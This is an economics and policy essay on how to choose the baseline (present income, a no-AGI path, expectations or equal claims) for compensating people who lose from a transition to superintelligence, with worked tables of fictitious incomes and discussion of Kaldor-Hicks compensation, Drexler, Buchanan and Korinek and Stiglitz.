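# Who loses from a transition to superintelligence: choosing the baseline for compensation

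## What it means to lose from the transition, and one case judged four ways

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. On most accounts, it comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The transition is the period in which developers build AGI and then superintelligence, and these systems reshape the economy and the distribution of power. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, without trying to prove it likely, and ask what would follow for public policy. In their scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude.

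Growth like that could leave some people with far more than others. Wage income is more evenly distributed than capital income, so machines that replace workers and send a larger share of income to the owners of capital would widen inequality, other things equal. Bostrom and colleagues add that skills, investments and business models could lose their value quickly while a few lucky bets pay off enormously. The same event may make one person a vast fortune and ruin another's career, which raises the question of whether the fortune could pay for the loss. The answer depends on how much the second person has lost, and that depends on what we compare their new life with.

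### Losses and repayment

The situation with which one compares a person's outcome is the baseline. A person whose outcome is worse than the baseline is a loser, and the loss is the baseline value minus the outcome, counted only when the result is positive:

loss = max(0, baseline value − outcome)

Someone with a baseline of 70 and an outcome of 60 has lost 10. If someone else has a baseline of 25 and an outcome of 35, he has lost nothing, and his gain of 10 does not offset anyone else's loss. The bill is the sum of all the losses, which is the smallest amount of money that would bring every loser back up to their baseline.

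A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off than the baseline. It is attractive because nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But Friedman points out in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that almost no change affecting a significant number of people meets this condition. Hicks (1939) explains why in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. Any ordinary change of economic policy moves prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. A fall in the price of bread, for example, helps the people who eat it but hurts those who rent out wheat fields.

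Economists in fact used bread as their example when they worked out a substitute. In 1846 the British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of grain high. Consumers gained and landowners lost. Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption that his fellow economist Lionel Robbins thought unwarranted. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that nobody needed such a comparison, according to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his argument that it is enough to show that, with the losers fully compensated, everybody else would "still be better off than before". Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually get any money was a political question, on which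 an economist as such had little to say.

Hicks reached the same test in the same year. He first defined a "permitted reorganisation" strictly, as one that makes no individual worse off. He saw that no simple reform of a market economy could qualify, so he widened the definition to include any reorganisation that would allow the winners to compensate the losers and still show a net advantage. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, and the compensation it requires is hypothetical, since the winners need not pay. Actual compensation means that the losers get the money, and only this can turn a change that harms people into a Pareto improvement. Without it, economists call the change a "potential" Pareto improvement, because the losers remain worse off.

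Hicks acknowledged that the winners from past reforms had usually not compensated the losers, and wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not conclude that winners should always pay, because some losses are risks that people ought to have allowed for. He thought this consideration probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. A firm that sells AI translation could use this argument against compensating the translators it puts out of work. The translators would have to answer that superintelligence is not an ordinary invention and that nobody could have insured a career against it.

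Economists still disagree about the Kaldor-Hicks test. *CBA Generalized*, a paper on cost-benefit analysis, describes one camp that accepts the test and uses it to judge policies, and another that recognises only Pareto efficiency unless the value judgments are made explicit. The crux is whether the winners' ability to compensate the losers matters if they never do so. A burglar who values a painting more than its owner does could have paid for it, but that does not excuse the burglary. Defenders of the test can reply that over many reforms most people win more often than they lose, so the gains and losses roughly even out. This argument is respectable for tariffs and railways, but much weaker for a single transition, after which the losers may have no later chance to catch up.

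### The arithmetic of abundance

Superintelligence seems to make this dispute unnecessary. If the winners gain enough, they can compensate everyone at a cost they would hardly notice, which narrows the gap between being able to pay and being willing to. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of world GDP could give every human being a guaranteed basic income of $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. They argue that the case for a basic income would then be stronger than it is now, when the policy would pay much less, take a larger share of GDP and discourage people from working.

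Their calculation starts from the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. Paying each of them $40,000 a year costs $304 trillion annually, which is 5 percent of world output only if output is about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 the world produced $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values goods at common prices so that a haircut in a poor country counts for as much as the same haircut in a rich one. The economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or roughly six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, the economy could double every year or even every month, in which case six doublings would take six years or six months.

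The sum can be updated with the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, which projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. The IMF's October forecast has the same 3.1 percent growth for 2026 as the April one, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so the April totals are still a fair guide. The right-hand column uses a world population rounded to 8.3 billion.

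| | Output of 2017, population of 2018 | Output and population of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People to pay | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Yearly cost of $40,000 each | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
| Output at which this is 5 percent | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion |
| Growth needed, market exchange rates | 75-fold | 53-fold |
| Growth needed, PPP | 48-fold | 30-fold |
| What 5 percent of present output pays each person | $530 to $840 | $760 to $1,340 |

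Much of the world's apparent progress toward the goal since 2017 is due to inflation. Both output totals are in the dollars of their own year, and $40,000 buys less now than it did in 2017. Compounding the inflation-adjusted growth rates in the IMF tables puts output in 2026 only 26 to 31 percent above its 2017 level, while the number of people to pay has risen by about 9 percent. To give everyone what $40,000 bought in 2017, the economy would still have to grow roughly 40- to 65-fold, which would take 125 to 140 years at 3 percent a year. The calculation therefore depends on the jump in growth that Hanson describes, without which hardly anyone now alive would see the money.

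If a grant of $40,000 a year costs only 5 percent of output per person, then output per person is $800,000, whatever the population, and dividing output equally would give each person twenty times the grant. Two readers may agree on every figure in the table but disagree about whether the grant is generous or insulting, only because they differ over what people have a right to.

Abundance matters because someone who cares only slightly about strangers may give nothing while giving is expensive and a great deal once it is cheap. Bostrom and colleagues go further, suggesting that it may not matter much whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its output, as long as it gives something. (The engineer Eric Drexler uses similar abundance to argue for cooperation between rivals.) But the sum is only what the winners could pay, which makes it a Kaldor-Hicks test for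 the whole world, and nothing in it obliges them to pay. A rising total also doesn't guarantee that the gains are widespread. According to The Korea Times, 32 countries account for 95 percent of the world's growth in the IMF's October report, down from 54 in April.

Even if the money arrives, it may leave people worse off. A surgeon who earns $300,000 today and lives on the $40,000 grant after the transition has lost a great deal compared with her current income. By other measures she may have gained, if her hospital would have closed anyway or if the futuristic healthcare adds fifty years to her life. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will affect around 40 percent of jobs worldwide, "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated". That figure combines people who will earn more with people who will earn nothing, so it doesn't show how many will lose.

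### Four things to compare with

Kaldor's phrase "better off than before" already contains a baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference when a tariff is repealed, because what a landlord earned the year before is close to what he would have earned had Parliament kept the tariff, and probably close to what he expected to earn. In a transition that lasts years or decades, these amounts diverge. Hicks touched on this difficulty in a footnote, observing that many arrangements can't be improved without hurting someone, and that the starting point determines which of them can be reached without hurting anyone along the way. He was thinking of reforms that start from different economies, but the choice of baseline has the same effect within one economy because it changes who counts as hurt.

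There are four plausible baselines for deciding who loses. The first is people's present situation, so a loser is anyone who ends up with less than they have now. The second is the no-AGI path, the course their lives would take if nobody built AGI. The third is what they expected. A stricter version of it counts only legitimate expectations, those a person was entitled to rely on, and leaves out mere forecasts and hopes. The fourth is the control they have a claim to, whatever they had or expected. This could be a say over their own life and the shared future, or a share of the resources that decide that future. Most people seem to value at least a modest amount of control highly. As Bostrom and colleagues remark, most of us would much rather be certain of power over our own life than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none.

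### Five people and four bills

This example uses five fictitious people: a translator, a subsistence farmer, a coal miner, the founder of an AI company that came second in the race, and a shareholder in the company that won. Their yearly incomes, also fictitious, are in thousands of dollars.

| | Today | No-AGI path | Expected | After the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
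| Farmer | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Coal miner | 40 | 25 | 38 | 35 |
| Founder of the rival firm | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Shareholder in the winning firm | 500 | 700 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Total | 692 | 920 | 1,831 | 5,515 |

Here is a possible story for each row. The translator's trade was growing. Without AGI her pay would have risen to 70, and she had counted on 90. After the transition, machines do most translation, and she earns 60 checking their work. The miner's pit was in decline. Without AGI his pay would have fallen to 25, though he had expected it to stay almost the same. The transition increases demand for electricity, which keeps his pay at 35. The founder is rich after the transition, but less rich than she expected to be.

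The total is eight times what it was, so if abundance alone could make everyone a winner, it should do so here. The table below shows the result of applying the formula for a loss to each row. For claims to control, it uses a crude version, an equal claim to the total of 5,515, or 1,103 each.

| Baseline | Losers and their losses | Bill | Gains of the winners | Gains minus bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
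| Today's income | Miner 5 | 5 | 4,828 | 4,823 |
| No-AGI path | Translator 10 | 10 | 4,605 | 4,595 |
| Expectations | Translator 30, miner 3, founder 600 | 633 | 4,317 | 3,684 |
| Equal claim | Translator 1,043, farmer 1,083, miner 1,068, founder 703 | 3,897 | 3,897 | 0 |

Compared with today, only the miner loses, and 5 would compensate him. Compared with the no-AGI path, he is 10 ahead and the translator is 10 behind, though their incomes are the same in both comparisons. A politician who says the transition left translators better off and a union official who says it cost them 10,000 a year each could both be using the same table.

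Of the bill of 633 for disappointed expectations, 600, or 95 percent, would go to a founder whose income has quadrupled. If the 1,000 she expected was only a hope, and a legitimate expectation requires something firmer, the bill shrinks to 33, for the translator and the miner. The size of the bill therefore depends on which expectations count as legitimate, and one cannot determine that from the figures.

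If everyone has an equal claim to the total, everyone loses except the shareholder, and the farmer, whose income has risen tenfold, loses the most. There is some sense in this seemingly perverse result. Nobody's rank has changed, from the shareholder at the top to the farmer at the bottom, but the shareholder's portion of the total has risen from 72 to 91 percent. In Bostrom and colleagues' terms, this is concentration (wealth becomes more unequal) without permutation (future wealth no longer corresponds to present wealth). The translator earns a fifth more than she did, but her portion of the total has fallen from 7 percent to 1. If influence over the future goes to those with the largest portion of its resources, she has less of it than before, which a comparison with her old salary would not show. Equal incomes are still a crude proxy for an equal say, because one may believe that everybody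 has an equal claim to a say without believing that everybody should have the same income.

The right-hand column gives the result of the Kaldor-Hicks test, gains minus the bill. This always equals the total after the transition minus the total of the baseline values. For today's incomes, it is 5,515 − 692 = 4,823. When income is the only good, the test therefore compares two totals, and the transition passes easily against today, the no-AGI path and expectations. Against the equal claim the result is zero, as it would be for any set of claims that add up to the whole output. The shareholder could repay everyone in full but would keep only her own 1,103, so the winners cannot repay the losers and still gain.

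### Income as a stand-in for welfare

Income serves here as an imperfect measure of welfare. If the goods that the miner buys became one eighth cheaper, his 35 would buy what 40 buys now and his loss would vanish. If his rent doubled, he would lose much more than 5. Economists account for such price changes with the compensating variation, which for a loser is the amount of money that would make the person as well off at the new prices as in the old position. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law traces this measure to Hicks. The incomes in the table should be read as already corrected for prices in this way, but they still leave out health, length of life and the pleasure or misery of one's work. Superintelligence might bring a life no longer limited by ageing, which the miner could well think worth more than 5,000 a year, and the translator might mind losing her craft more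 than losing any sum of money. The table also assumes that all five people survive the transition.

Keeping to a single good avoids a contradiction that Tibor Scitovsky found in the Kaldor-Hicks test in 1941. Suppose Adam has two loaves and Eve has one bottle of wine, and a reform would leave Adam with one loaf and Eve with two bottles. Adam would prefer a loaf and a bottle to two loaves, and Eve would prefer a loaf and a bottle to two bottles. Adam loses from the reform, but Eve could give him one of her bottles. He would then be better off than at the start, and she would still have the one bottle she began with, so the reform passes the test. But undoing the reform passes too. Eve would lose from the reversal, but Adam could give her a loaf. She would then be better off than with two bottles, and he would still have one loaf, as he did after the reform. Each situation therefore counts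 as better than the other, which Scitovsky called an "absurd result".

No such reversal can happen when there is only one good or when relative prices stay the same. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law gives both as cases in which one may safely add up gains and losses. The five incomes are therefore consistent with one another. A real transition could change relative prices a great deal. Legal advice could become nearly free while land stayed scarce and handmade goods became a luxury for people who care about them. An estimate of the world's net gain would then deserve more suspicion than the same subtraction in a table with five rows.

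### Paying the bills

The next table assumes that the shareholder actually pays and that her paying does not reduce the total. It shows who is still below each baseline after various payments, and by how much. One of the last two rows treats the $40,000 income as a floor, topping up anyone who earns less, and the other treats it as a grant to all five people on top of what they earn.

| Payment | Below today's income | Below the no-AGI path | Below expectations | Total shortfall from equal claims |
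|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to the miner | Nobody | Translator 10 | Translator 30, founder 600 | 3,892 |
| 10 to the translator | Miner 5 | Nobody | Translator 20, miner 3, founder 600 | 3,887 |
| 633 to the translator, miner and founder | Miner 2 | Nobody | Nobody | 3,264 |
| Floor of 40 | Nobody | Translator 10 | Translator 30, founder 600 | 3,872 |
| Grant of 40 to each | Nobody | Nobody | Founder 560 | 3,737 |

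If the shareholder pays the miner 5, about a thousandth of what she has gained relative to today, the transition becomes a Pareto improvement on today's incomes. Nobody has then lost by that baseline, but some people have still lost by each of the others. The translator is 10 short of the no-AGI path, the translator and the founder have less than they expected, and four of the five people are far short of an equal share.

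A larger compensation bill does not always cover the losses in a smaller one, so a government that pays the largest bill it can afford may still leave some losses uncovered. Compensating people for disappointed expectations costs 633, more than a hundred times the miner's loss of 5, and brings the translator to 90 and the founder to 1,000. But the miner gets only 3, because he had expected 38 and received 35. He ends at 38, which is 2 below what he earns today, because this compensation excludes the part of the decline he foresaw.

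The $40,000 income, at least in its more generous version, does better than one might expect of a payment designed without these five people in mind. A grant of 40 to each costs 200, or 3.6 percent of the total, well inside the 5 percent that Bostrom and colleagues had in mind. It leaves nobody below today's income or the no-AGI path, and only the founder ends up with less than expected. The floor costs 25 and does nothing for the translator, who earns too much to qualify. Both policies could be described as a guaranteed income of $40,000, but measured against the no-AGI path, the translator loses from the transition under the floor and not under the grant.

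With an equal division, no one in the table would lose by any of the four baselines. At 1,103 each, all five would have at least their equal share and more than they earn today, would have earned without AGI, or expected to earn. This is true even of the founder, with her 1,000. But the result depends on the total being this large and not shrinking when the shareholder gives up 3,897 of her 5,000. Losing 78 percent of her income might change what she does, though losing 5 is unlikely to. Hicks warned that almost every way of paying compensation will have some influence on production, and that an economist should not approve a reform before counting those effects.

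## The present as the baseline

In the five-person case, compensating the losers costs least when today's incomes are the baseline, and the faster an economy grows, the smaller that cost becomes relative to the winners' gains. Eric Drexler used this point to argue for cooperation between rivals in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in an essay of the same name, published in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in August 2024. The essay defines a "Paretotopian" outcome as one that makes almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off "compared to the current state". Drexler does not defend this baseline against alternatives, perhaps because he wants to persuade people who might fight over resources that they would do better to agree. Such people probably judge an offer by what they already have.

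### Two parties and a growing total

In Drexler's model, two parties, A and B, each hold half of a total of 1. While the total is fixed, A can gain only what B loses. If the total grows by 50 percent, to 1.5, and A takes 90 percent of the new total, B goes from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total instead grows 1000-fold and A again takes 90 percent, B has 100, which is 200 times what B began with.

Drexler points out that B's preference between two greedy strategies by A reverses as growth increases. After 50 percent growth, B would rather see A take all the gains, which leaves B with 0.5 of the original total, than 90 percent of the new total, which leaves B with 0.15. After 1000-fold growth, B would much prefer A to take 90 percent of the new total.

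Drexler concludes that A then has little reason to be greedy. He measures utility by the logarithm of each party's holdings, so every doubling counts the same. But on that scale, moving from half of the total to 90 percent is worth the same to A however large the total is, because it always multiplies A's holdings by 1.8. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a logarithm alone doesn't capture what he has in mind. It makes a choice between $100,000 and $200,000 a year exactly as important as a choice between $100 million and $200 million, though most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall.

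The logarithm does show how much A would risk by trying to take more than half. Suppose A can have half of the new total for certain, or can try to seize 90 percent and return to 0.5 if the attempt fails. After 50 percent growth, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 41 percent chance of success. After 1000-fold growth, that threshold rises to 92 percent, and it would be higher still if a failed attempt destroyed some of what A already has.

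| Growth of the total | What 10 percent is worth | Smallest share that leaves B no worse off than at the start | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.15 | 33.3 percent | 41 percent |
| 50-fold | 5 | 1 percent | 87 percent |
| 1000-fold | 100 | 0.05 percent | 92 percent |

After 1000-fold growth (the third column), B could receive 0.05 percent of the total without counting as a loser, because 0.05 percent of 1000 is the 0.5 that B had at the start. A would then have 1,999 times as much as B. The problem remains with more people. Everyone's present holdings add up to 1, so the winners could give everyone what they have now with 0.1 percent of the new total and divide the other 99.9 percent as they pleased. Someone who uses only this baseline can therefore object to almost no division of the gains.

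Drexler doesn't want a division like that. In the talk he asks for a "reasonable division of gains", and he expects A to offer one because greed would provoke a conflict that A might lose. But this argument relies on more than the baseline, and it protects B only while B can threaten A. A party too weak to do so would have to rely on A's generosity. Drexler also imagines ending poverty while preserving relative wealth, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having orbital spacecraft. That would be a very good result compared with what the poor have now, though he admits that some people's wish for power over others would remain a problem.

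He states his own reservation in another footnote to the essay, where he writes that greater resources do not address the "deep disruptions of human affairs" that seem inevitable in any scenario of great technological capability. He calls it a moot point in practice whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present. This is a large concession, because he defined the good outcome by comparing it with the current state, and the model compares only resources. A teacher with 200 times her old income may still have lost her school, her colleagues and her sense of purpose. The question may be moot for a diplomat who has to deal with the transition either way, but anyone working out what the teacher is owed has to consider it.

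### The case for starting from here

The present is a practical baseline because people can observe it. Payrolls, tax returns and land registers record much of what people have now, whereas nobody can look up what a translator would have earned in 2040 without AGI. The present is also fairly hard to manipulate. A claimant can exaggerate the career she expected, or hire an economist to forecast a lucrative one, but she can't easily change the income on a tax return she has already filed.

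The economist James Buchanan gave a deeper reason in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). People who want to change their society's rules must choose between what exists and what might exist, and so "We start from here". Buchanan denied that he was defending the status quo, and remarked that almost any of us would privately prefer a different arrangement. Peter Boettke, writing in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), reads him as giving the status quo "absolutely no normative weight".

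Buchanan starts from the present because the alternative is to change people's rights without their agreement, and whoever imposed the change would need to have got the right to do so from somewhere. He imagines a person who thinks she owns ten units of some resource until an outside power takes five. If the outside power was always entitled to take them, she never really owned ten. Changing rights by agreement avoids this problem, and people can only agree to move from where they are.

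Buchanan expected the present distribution to change. In his example, A would have ten units and B two without law. They agree to disarm, and because they no longer use resources to fight, A has fifteen and B seven. Years later, A believes that without law they would now get six each. A may then accept thirteen and let B have nine, because the old division has become hard to defend.

But a change in strength need not favour the poorer party. If AI meant that A no longer needed B's labour or feared B's resistance, A could threaten to end the agreement, and B might agree to accept five. B would then be worse off than at present, despite having consented to the change. Buchanan's argument therefore supports bargaining from the present, but not a promise that people will not fall below it.

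A strict rule of agreement also has the opposite danger. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* takes seriously two complaints that critics make about Buchanan's preference for unanimity. They object that the existing rules need a smaller coalition to survive than any rival needs to replace them, and that people who happen to like the existing rules get excessive power to block everyone else. Under a unanimity rule, a coal miner who stood to lose $5,000 a year could hold up the transition until somebody paid him $5 million. A government could avoid this by setting the amount itself, at $5,000, but the miner would not have agreed to it, which again raises Buchanan's question about who does the imposing.

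### Holdings with a bad history

If a dictator once seized a family's farm and gave it to his brother-in-law, the present baseline protects the brother-in-law. He counts as a loser if a court returns the farm, while the family counts as having lost nothing if it never gets the farm back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general argument of this kind in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) summarises Sunstein's argument as saying that the judges' main mistake was to treat the common-law market as part of nature. They used it as the baseline for judging state action, so any redistributive law looked like interference.

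Sunstein later called this way of thinking "status quo neutrality". A government seems neutral if it respects existing holdings and partisan if it disturbs them. According to Bennett's *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Sunstein objects that the legal system created those holdings. Leaving them alone is therefore also a government action, and it needs a reason.

Bernstein disputes the history, arguing that the judges of the period did not think the common law was part of nature and were not trying to preserve a natural distribution of wealth. He may be right about the judges, but that would not strengthen the brother-in-law's title to the farm. Bennett's objection matters more here. Sunstein himself defends stable property because it lets people plan and invest and gives them some independence from arbitrary state decisions. People would lose this stability if officials had to justify every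 holding again each time they considered a new regulation. Bennett also complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good enough reason.

Buchanan knew that many present holdings come from past violations. He thought this did not change where we start, but that it made the present distribution harder to maintain. When holdings are far from anything people could expect from a new agreement, more people break the rules, and enforcing the rules costs more. Those who gained from past violations may then have good reason to give up some of what they hold.

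Abundance makes the dispute less fierce than it would be in an ordinary land reform. If bringing everyone up to their present holdings takes 0.1 percent of the new total, a government can let the brother-in-law keep the farm and still have plenty left to compensate the family. People can accept present holdings as a floor for everyone without believing that the present distribution is just. But the family's grievance then becomes a claim on the other 99.9 percent, and present holdings provide no basis for dividing that.

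### Bias towards the present

Someone with no unjust gains to protect may still favour the present simply because it is the present. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred what they had and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable service at the higher price.

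Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. People who think that raising some quantity would have bad consequences are asked whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount happens to be better than those near it, since few amounts are. For example, someone who objects that AI will reduce the share of national income that goes to wages can be asked whether increasing that share would be good. If they say no, they have to explain why today's share is better than a higher or lower one.

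There can be good reasons to keep the status quo. One is that change is expensive. The United States, for example, might be better off with metric units but still be right to avoid the cost of switching. Another is risk, if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge in a footnote that their reversal test is less definite about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. A transition to superintelligence would be such a change. Clarke (2016) goes further, arguing that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

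To deal with the burden of switching, Bostrom and Ord add a story about a poisoned water supply. The poison dulls everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep people as they are, and Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

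All of this concerns whether a change is good overall. A person can be free of status quo bias, welcome the transition, and still think that the miner should not bear its costs. Some attachment to the present is also not a mistake. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students were randomly given either a mug or a large chocolate bar, and about 90 percent declined to swap. They may have grown fond of what they had, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this need not be irrational. If people get attached to things, taking those things away hurts them, and compensation ought to cover that hurt.

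A present baseline also ignores where people's incomes are heading. A miner at a declining pit and a translator in a growing trade may have the same income this year but very different prospects. A medical student has almost no income, so by this baseline she would lose almost nothing if machines replaced all doctors on the day she graduated. Averaging income over several years would smooth out a bad harvest or a good bonus, but it would still leave out what she expected to earn as a doctor.

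### The price of giving something up

In economics, a person's willingness to accept is the least money she would take to give something up, and her willingness to pay is the most she would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies of the two amounts in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay. The gap was larger for things that people do not ordinarily buy and sell. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt analysed 76 studies in 2014 and found a ratio of about 3.3, using a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very large answers.

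Limited income explains part of the gap without any appeal to psychology. A nurse on $40,000 a year can't pay more than she has to keep her vocation, but she can ask for any amount to give it up, especially if nothing else would replace it. Say she would pay at most $10,000 a year to keep nursing. At the two average ratios, she would want $33,000 or $70,000 a year to stop. If her present job is the baseline, she is losing something she has, so the larger amounts apply. If she has no claim to the job, its value to her is the $10,000 she would pay for it. Choosing the present as the baseline can therefore make the compensation several times larger, even when everyone agrees on what has happened to her. Relying on the larger amounts also weakens the claim that the present is hard to manipulate, because an official can check her salary but has to take her word for what she would accept.

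The gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it can make the present look best, whatever the present is. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 from a data centre next to a pianist's house, and the pianist would want $150,000 to give up her quiet. The company can't compensate her and still gain, so the data centre fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Now suppose the data centre is already there, and the pianist would pay only $50,000 to have it removed. That isn't enough to compensate the company for losing $100,000, so removing the data centre also fails the test.

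The opposite happens in Scitovsky's reversal, the case of Adam's loaves and Eve's wine. Making the change and undoing it both pass the test, because the goods the winners can offer depend on where they start. Scitovsky proposed counting a change as an improvement only if it passes and undoing it fails. This prevents the contradiction, but it gives no verdict for Adam and Eve, or for the pianist and the company. Without a verdict, people are likely to leave things as they are, which again favors the present.

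### Grandfathering, dates and units

Governments often use the present as a baseline without any theory. Under a hold-harmless rule, nobody gets less from a new system than they got from the old one. American states often include such a rule when they change how they fund schools, so a district that is losing pupils may keep receiving money for children who have left. Under grandfathering, people who already hold a benefit keep it on the old terms, while newcomers get the new ones. For example, a firm might keep its current translators at full pay and hire no more. This would protect those translators but would not help a student who has spent four years learning Japanese.

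If the present is the baseline, the choice of date is decisive. The word "grandfathering" comes from laws in the American South such as Louisiana's of 1898, which exempted a man from new voting tests if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1867. Hardly any Black men in Louisiana could vote on that date. The drafters presented the exemption as only protecting what people already had, but they used the date to decide who those people were.

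A baseline date in the past prevents people from inflating their claims. When the United States began to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, it based most of the permits on the fuel that each station had burned from 1985 to 1987. Congress passed the law in 1990, so it was too late for anyone to burn extra coal to get more permits. If a government announced today that it would guarantee people's incomes as of next December, some people would arrange large bonuses in November to raise the income they were guaranteed.

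The present is a difficult baseline for AI because the transition has no obvious start date. Suppose an illustrator earned $60,000 a year before image generators appeared, earns $45,000 now and will earn $50,000 after the transition. She gains $5,000 a year measured from now but loses $10,000 measured from before image generators. The longer a government waits to fix the baseline date, the more of the damage happens before that date and goes uncounted.

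Finally, a guarantee that people will have as much as before must specify whether that means dollars or purchasing power. A nominal guarantee promises the same number of dollars, so if prices double, a $30,000 pension buys what $15,000 used to. When Britain moved people from older benefits to Universal Credit, it topped up those who would otherwise have lost money at the changeover, but it reduces the top-up as other parts of their benefit rise. A guarantee in real terms promises the same purchasing power, which is usually closer to what people mean. But a price index follows average spending, so cheap machine-made goods could pull it down while a pensioner's rent goes up.

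A relative guarantee would promise each party the same share of the total as before, which matters to anyone who fears that others will use their wealth to gain power over them. Drexler's result would no longer hold under this guarantee. B's baseline would be half the total, or 500 after 1000-fold growth. With a 10 percent share, B would have 100, which is 200 times as much as before but 400 below the baseline. The two shares always add up to the whole, so one can rise only if the other falls, however much the total grows.

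## The world without AGI as the baseline

Guaranteeing people their current income, even adjusted for inflation, leaves out the raises they would have received without AGI. The counterfactual account of harm includes those raises, because on this account an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had it not happened. The baseline for the transition is therefore how she would have fared without AGI, and what she has now matters only as evidence of that.

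The account gives sensible answers where a comparison with the past goes wrong. If a thief takes a birthday cheque from a woman's letterbox before she has seen it, she is as rich as she was the day before, but he has harmed her. If a surgeon amputates a gangrenous foot, the patient has lost a foot, but he would have died without the operation. The transition is like the theft for the translator, whose pay would have risen to 70 without it, and like the operation for the coal miner, whose pay would have fallen to 25.

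Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and her pay, after inflation, would rise by 2 percent a year without AGI. In 15 years she would earn $50,000 × 1.02^15, or about $67,300. If the transition keeps her pay at $50,000, she has lost nothing compared with today, but she ends up earning 26 percent less than she would have without AGI. Over the 15 years, she earns about $132,000 less in total, which is more than two and a half years' pay.

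| Yearly change in real pay without AGI | Income after 15 years without AGI | Position of a worker still on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 percent | $31,700 | 58 percent above the path |
| 1 percent | $58,000 | 14 percent below |
| 2 percent | $67,300 | 26 percent below |
| 3 percent | $77,900 | 36 percent below |

The size of the claim depends on the growth forecast. A lawyer for the worker could assume 2 percent growth and a lawyer for an AI company 1 percent, and the worker's claim would be more than twice as large under the first assumption.

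### When everyone could gain

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) sets out the conditions under which AI could be a Pareto improvement. It compares the economy before and after an innovation, other things equal, so the economy before the innovation is the same as the economy without it. Over 15 years, however, ordinary growth would raise incomes even without AGI. Compensation that meets the paper's conditions may therefore still leave people worse off than they would have been without AGI.

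They begin with an ideal world in which people can insure against an innovation before they know whether they will be inventors or workers. The winners would then pay the losers, and everyone would gain. In the real world nobody sells such a policy. Before anyone has thought of AI, nobody can write a policy that covers it, and once people know that AI is likely, the premium alone would make a worker poorer. This supports the translators' reply to Hicks that nobody could have insured against such a loss. It also makes redistribution look less like charity, since redistribution does what the missing insurance would have done.

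Without insurance, whether everyone can gain depends on how well markets work and how much it costs to move money from winners to losers. If transfers cost nothing and markets otherwise work well, a technology that raises output always makes it possible for everyone to gain. If taxing the winners causes them to produce much less, there may be no transfer large enough to make the workers as well off as they were before.

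If markets work badly, an invention can even leave everybody worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is farming around the start of the twentieth century. Better methods made crop prices plummet, and farms lost much of their value. Many farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities and could not afford what city workers made, so workers in both places suffered. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

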